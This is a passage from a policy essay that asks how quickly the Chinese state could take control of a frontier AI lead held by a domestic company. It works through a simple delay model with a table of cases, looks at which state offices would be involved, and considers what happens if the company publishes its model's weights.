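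He also doubts that founders' freedom will last. In his account, Beijing lets companies compete and then draws the winners towards the state "through capital, silicon, and proximity to power". His main example is DeepSeek. He wrote in June that the national AI fund would lead its first funding round, but the fund ended up with 0.28% of the company. His suggestions for measuring state integration are still sensible, because they go beyond shareholdings. He would also consider how much of a company's revenue comes from government contracts, which key staff have official posts or Party membership, and whether the state can get the company's technology anywhere else.

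Automation is a more serious problem for the talent argument. Researchers are hard to replace now because they know how to make the next model. If a lead became decisive because AI had taken over most of that work, the state could do much more with a copy of the weights and enough chips, and would need far fewer willing people. Staff, and any founder who relied on being indispensable, would lose bargaining power just as the lead became most valuable. This would happen gradually, since people would still have to choose the goals, run the computers and notice when the system goes wrong.

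### How long the company would act alone

The step from authority to possession takes time, and a simple model shows how much depends on it. Suppose a lead lasts *L* months from the day the company has the model working. Officials need *d* months to notice, *c* months to decide what to do, and *e* months for the decision to take effect. The company then acts alone for this share of the lead:

(d + c + e) ÷ L

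If the delays add up to more than L, the lead is over before officials control any of it.

The inputs below are illustrative, not forecasts. The short lead, seven months, matches Epoch AI's estimate of China's average lag, which Mahmood (2026) cited in testimony to Congress. The longer lead, 18 months, is the midpoint of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes the United States can secure. In the fast case, officials act about as quickly as they did to stop Ant's listing and Didi's growth. The slow case allows three months for officials to notice, which is a guess, then about four months to decide and four for the decision to take effect, both based on the Manus affair.

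| Case | d | c | e | Total | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of an 18-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 29% | 11% |
| Slow | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | All of it | 61% |
| Slow, with an official inside the company | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 8.5 | All of it | 47% |
| Slow, with compulsory notice when training ends | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | All of it | 44% |
| Slow, with compulsory notice three months before training ends | −3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 71% | 28% |

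Even under the same laws and with an equally obedient company, the outcome depends on how quickly the state takes control and how long the lead lasts. If the state acts quickly and the lead is long, the lead belongs to the state almost from the start, but if the state acts slowly and the lead is short, the state never gets it.

An official inside the company, or a duty to report finished models, would only help the state notice a lead sooner. In the slow case, the state would still need about eight months to respond, which is longer than the short lead. Telling officials about a model before its training run ends would help more, because they could start deliberating before the lead began. But they would have to decide without knowing whether the model would be any good, and most large training runs do not produce a world-leading model.

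How long a decision takes to have effect also depends on what officials want. They can block a release in days, but directing research might take 24 months, if DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips is a guide. Even if officials noticed and decided as quickly as in the fast case, the total would be 25.5 months, longer than either lead. So the state could control publication almost immediately and still not direct the research before the lead ended.

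This makes it hard to believe both that a very short lead could be decisive and that a Chinese lead would automatically be the Party's. Situational Awareness suggests that a lead of "mere months" might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion. If so, a two-month delay matters a great deal, and the founder and his staff would make the most important decisions in those months.

The formula treats every month of a lead as equally valuable, which is probably wrong if AI is speeding up the company's research. A developer working at twice its rivals' pace would add 11 months of ordinary progress to its lead during the 11 months of the slow case. The lead would last longer, so the company's share of it would fall, but officials would arrive to find a much stronger company and would have much more reason to want control of it.

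### Which part of the state

All three arguments tend to treat the state as one actor. But the first official to hear of a breakthrough would work for a particular office, which would have its own uses for the news.

A city or provincial government that has subsidised the company might well hear of a breakthrough first, and would want Beijing to give it credit. But its leaders would also want to keep the company, so they would have a reason to play down anything that might prompt the central government to move the work elsewhere. A province could offer a founder money and some protection, but it has no power over exports or the army.

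The central ministries share responsibility for AI. In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Sheehan writes that the planning agency, the NDRC, leads the AI Plus programme and plays a critical part in computing power and data. The science ministry, which became the office of a Party commission on science and technology after a 2023 reorganisation, concentrates on long-term strategy. The industry ministry, MIIT, handles industrial uses of AI and does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules. Sheehan also mentions a coordinating role that the government has not made public, and finds it unclear how the coordination works or how well.

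A ministry could therefore veto a company's decisions without controlling its lead in AI. The Commerce Ministry might stop a company from sending its model abroad while the NDRC, which wants growth, pressed the company to sell it to factories across China. The army would presumably prefer to keep the model secret. A founder could exploit such disagreements for a while, since an official who wants something from the company has a reason to defend it against other officials.

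Only the Party centre could settle the argument and combine all these powers, and it can decide quickly when it chooses to. Xi reportedly stopped Ant's listing himself within days, while the ministries took about four months to decide on Manus. In the delay model, the time to decide therefore depends a good deal on whether the matter reaches Xi and on how many people have a reason to keep it from him.

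Which part of the state holds the lead also matters for the fears behind the argument that no company can refuse the state. Aschenbrenner's worst case is a single leader commanding robotic police and soldiers who never disobey. That would require the lead to reach Xi or a successor. A state security office with a copy of an older model would seriously threaten other countries' computer networks, but the model would not give anyone that kind of power. The army is an intermediate case, because it might withhold a model from the ministries but answers to a commission that Xi chairs.

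### If the company publishes the model

Once a developer publishes its model's weights, its rivals have the same model. Its remaining advantages are its knowledge of how it made the model, its unfinished work on the next one, and any customers it has won.

Rivals might even gain more from the release than China did, because running a model takes chips. Anthropic cites an estimate that, if Washington tightened its controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If each country used all its chips to run the published model, the United States could run about 11 copies for every Chinese one. Beijing would therefore have little reason to release a model that gave it a decisive lead.

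The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee treat open release as a deliberate state strategy to make foreigners dependent on Chinese technology. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Some newer licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Such dependence could be valuable to Beijing and could last for years, but foreign reliance on a model such as Qwen does not give China a more capable model than the one foreigners are using.

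David Lin thinks market pressures led Chinese companies to release open models. Short of chips and facing competition at home, they found they could win developers around the world by letting them run the models on their own hardware. He cites a study in which Chinese open models had 17.1% of global downloads, against 15.9% for American ones. His account better explains how the practice began, since companies were competing this way before the state praised it. The committees may still be right that officials have since adopted it for their own purposes.

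Neither explanation gives a company or the state much reason to publish a model that is far ahead. Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories are already moving away from open release by keeping their best models private. The evidence is mixed, because Baidu has kept the weights of ERNIE 5.0 private while Moonshot has published those of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The delays would matter even more if a founder did choose to publish. If the company released the weights two months after finishing the model, its exclusive lead would last two months, and in the fast case official control would take effect just as that lead ended. Officials currently plan to license new open releases automatically, so the state could secure the lead only if someone recognised the model as an exception before the upload.
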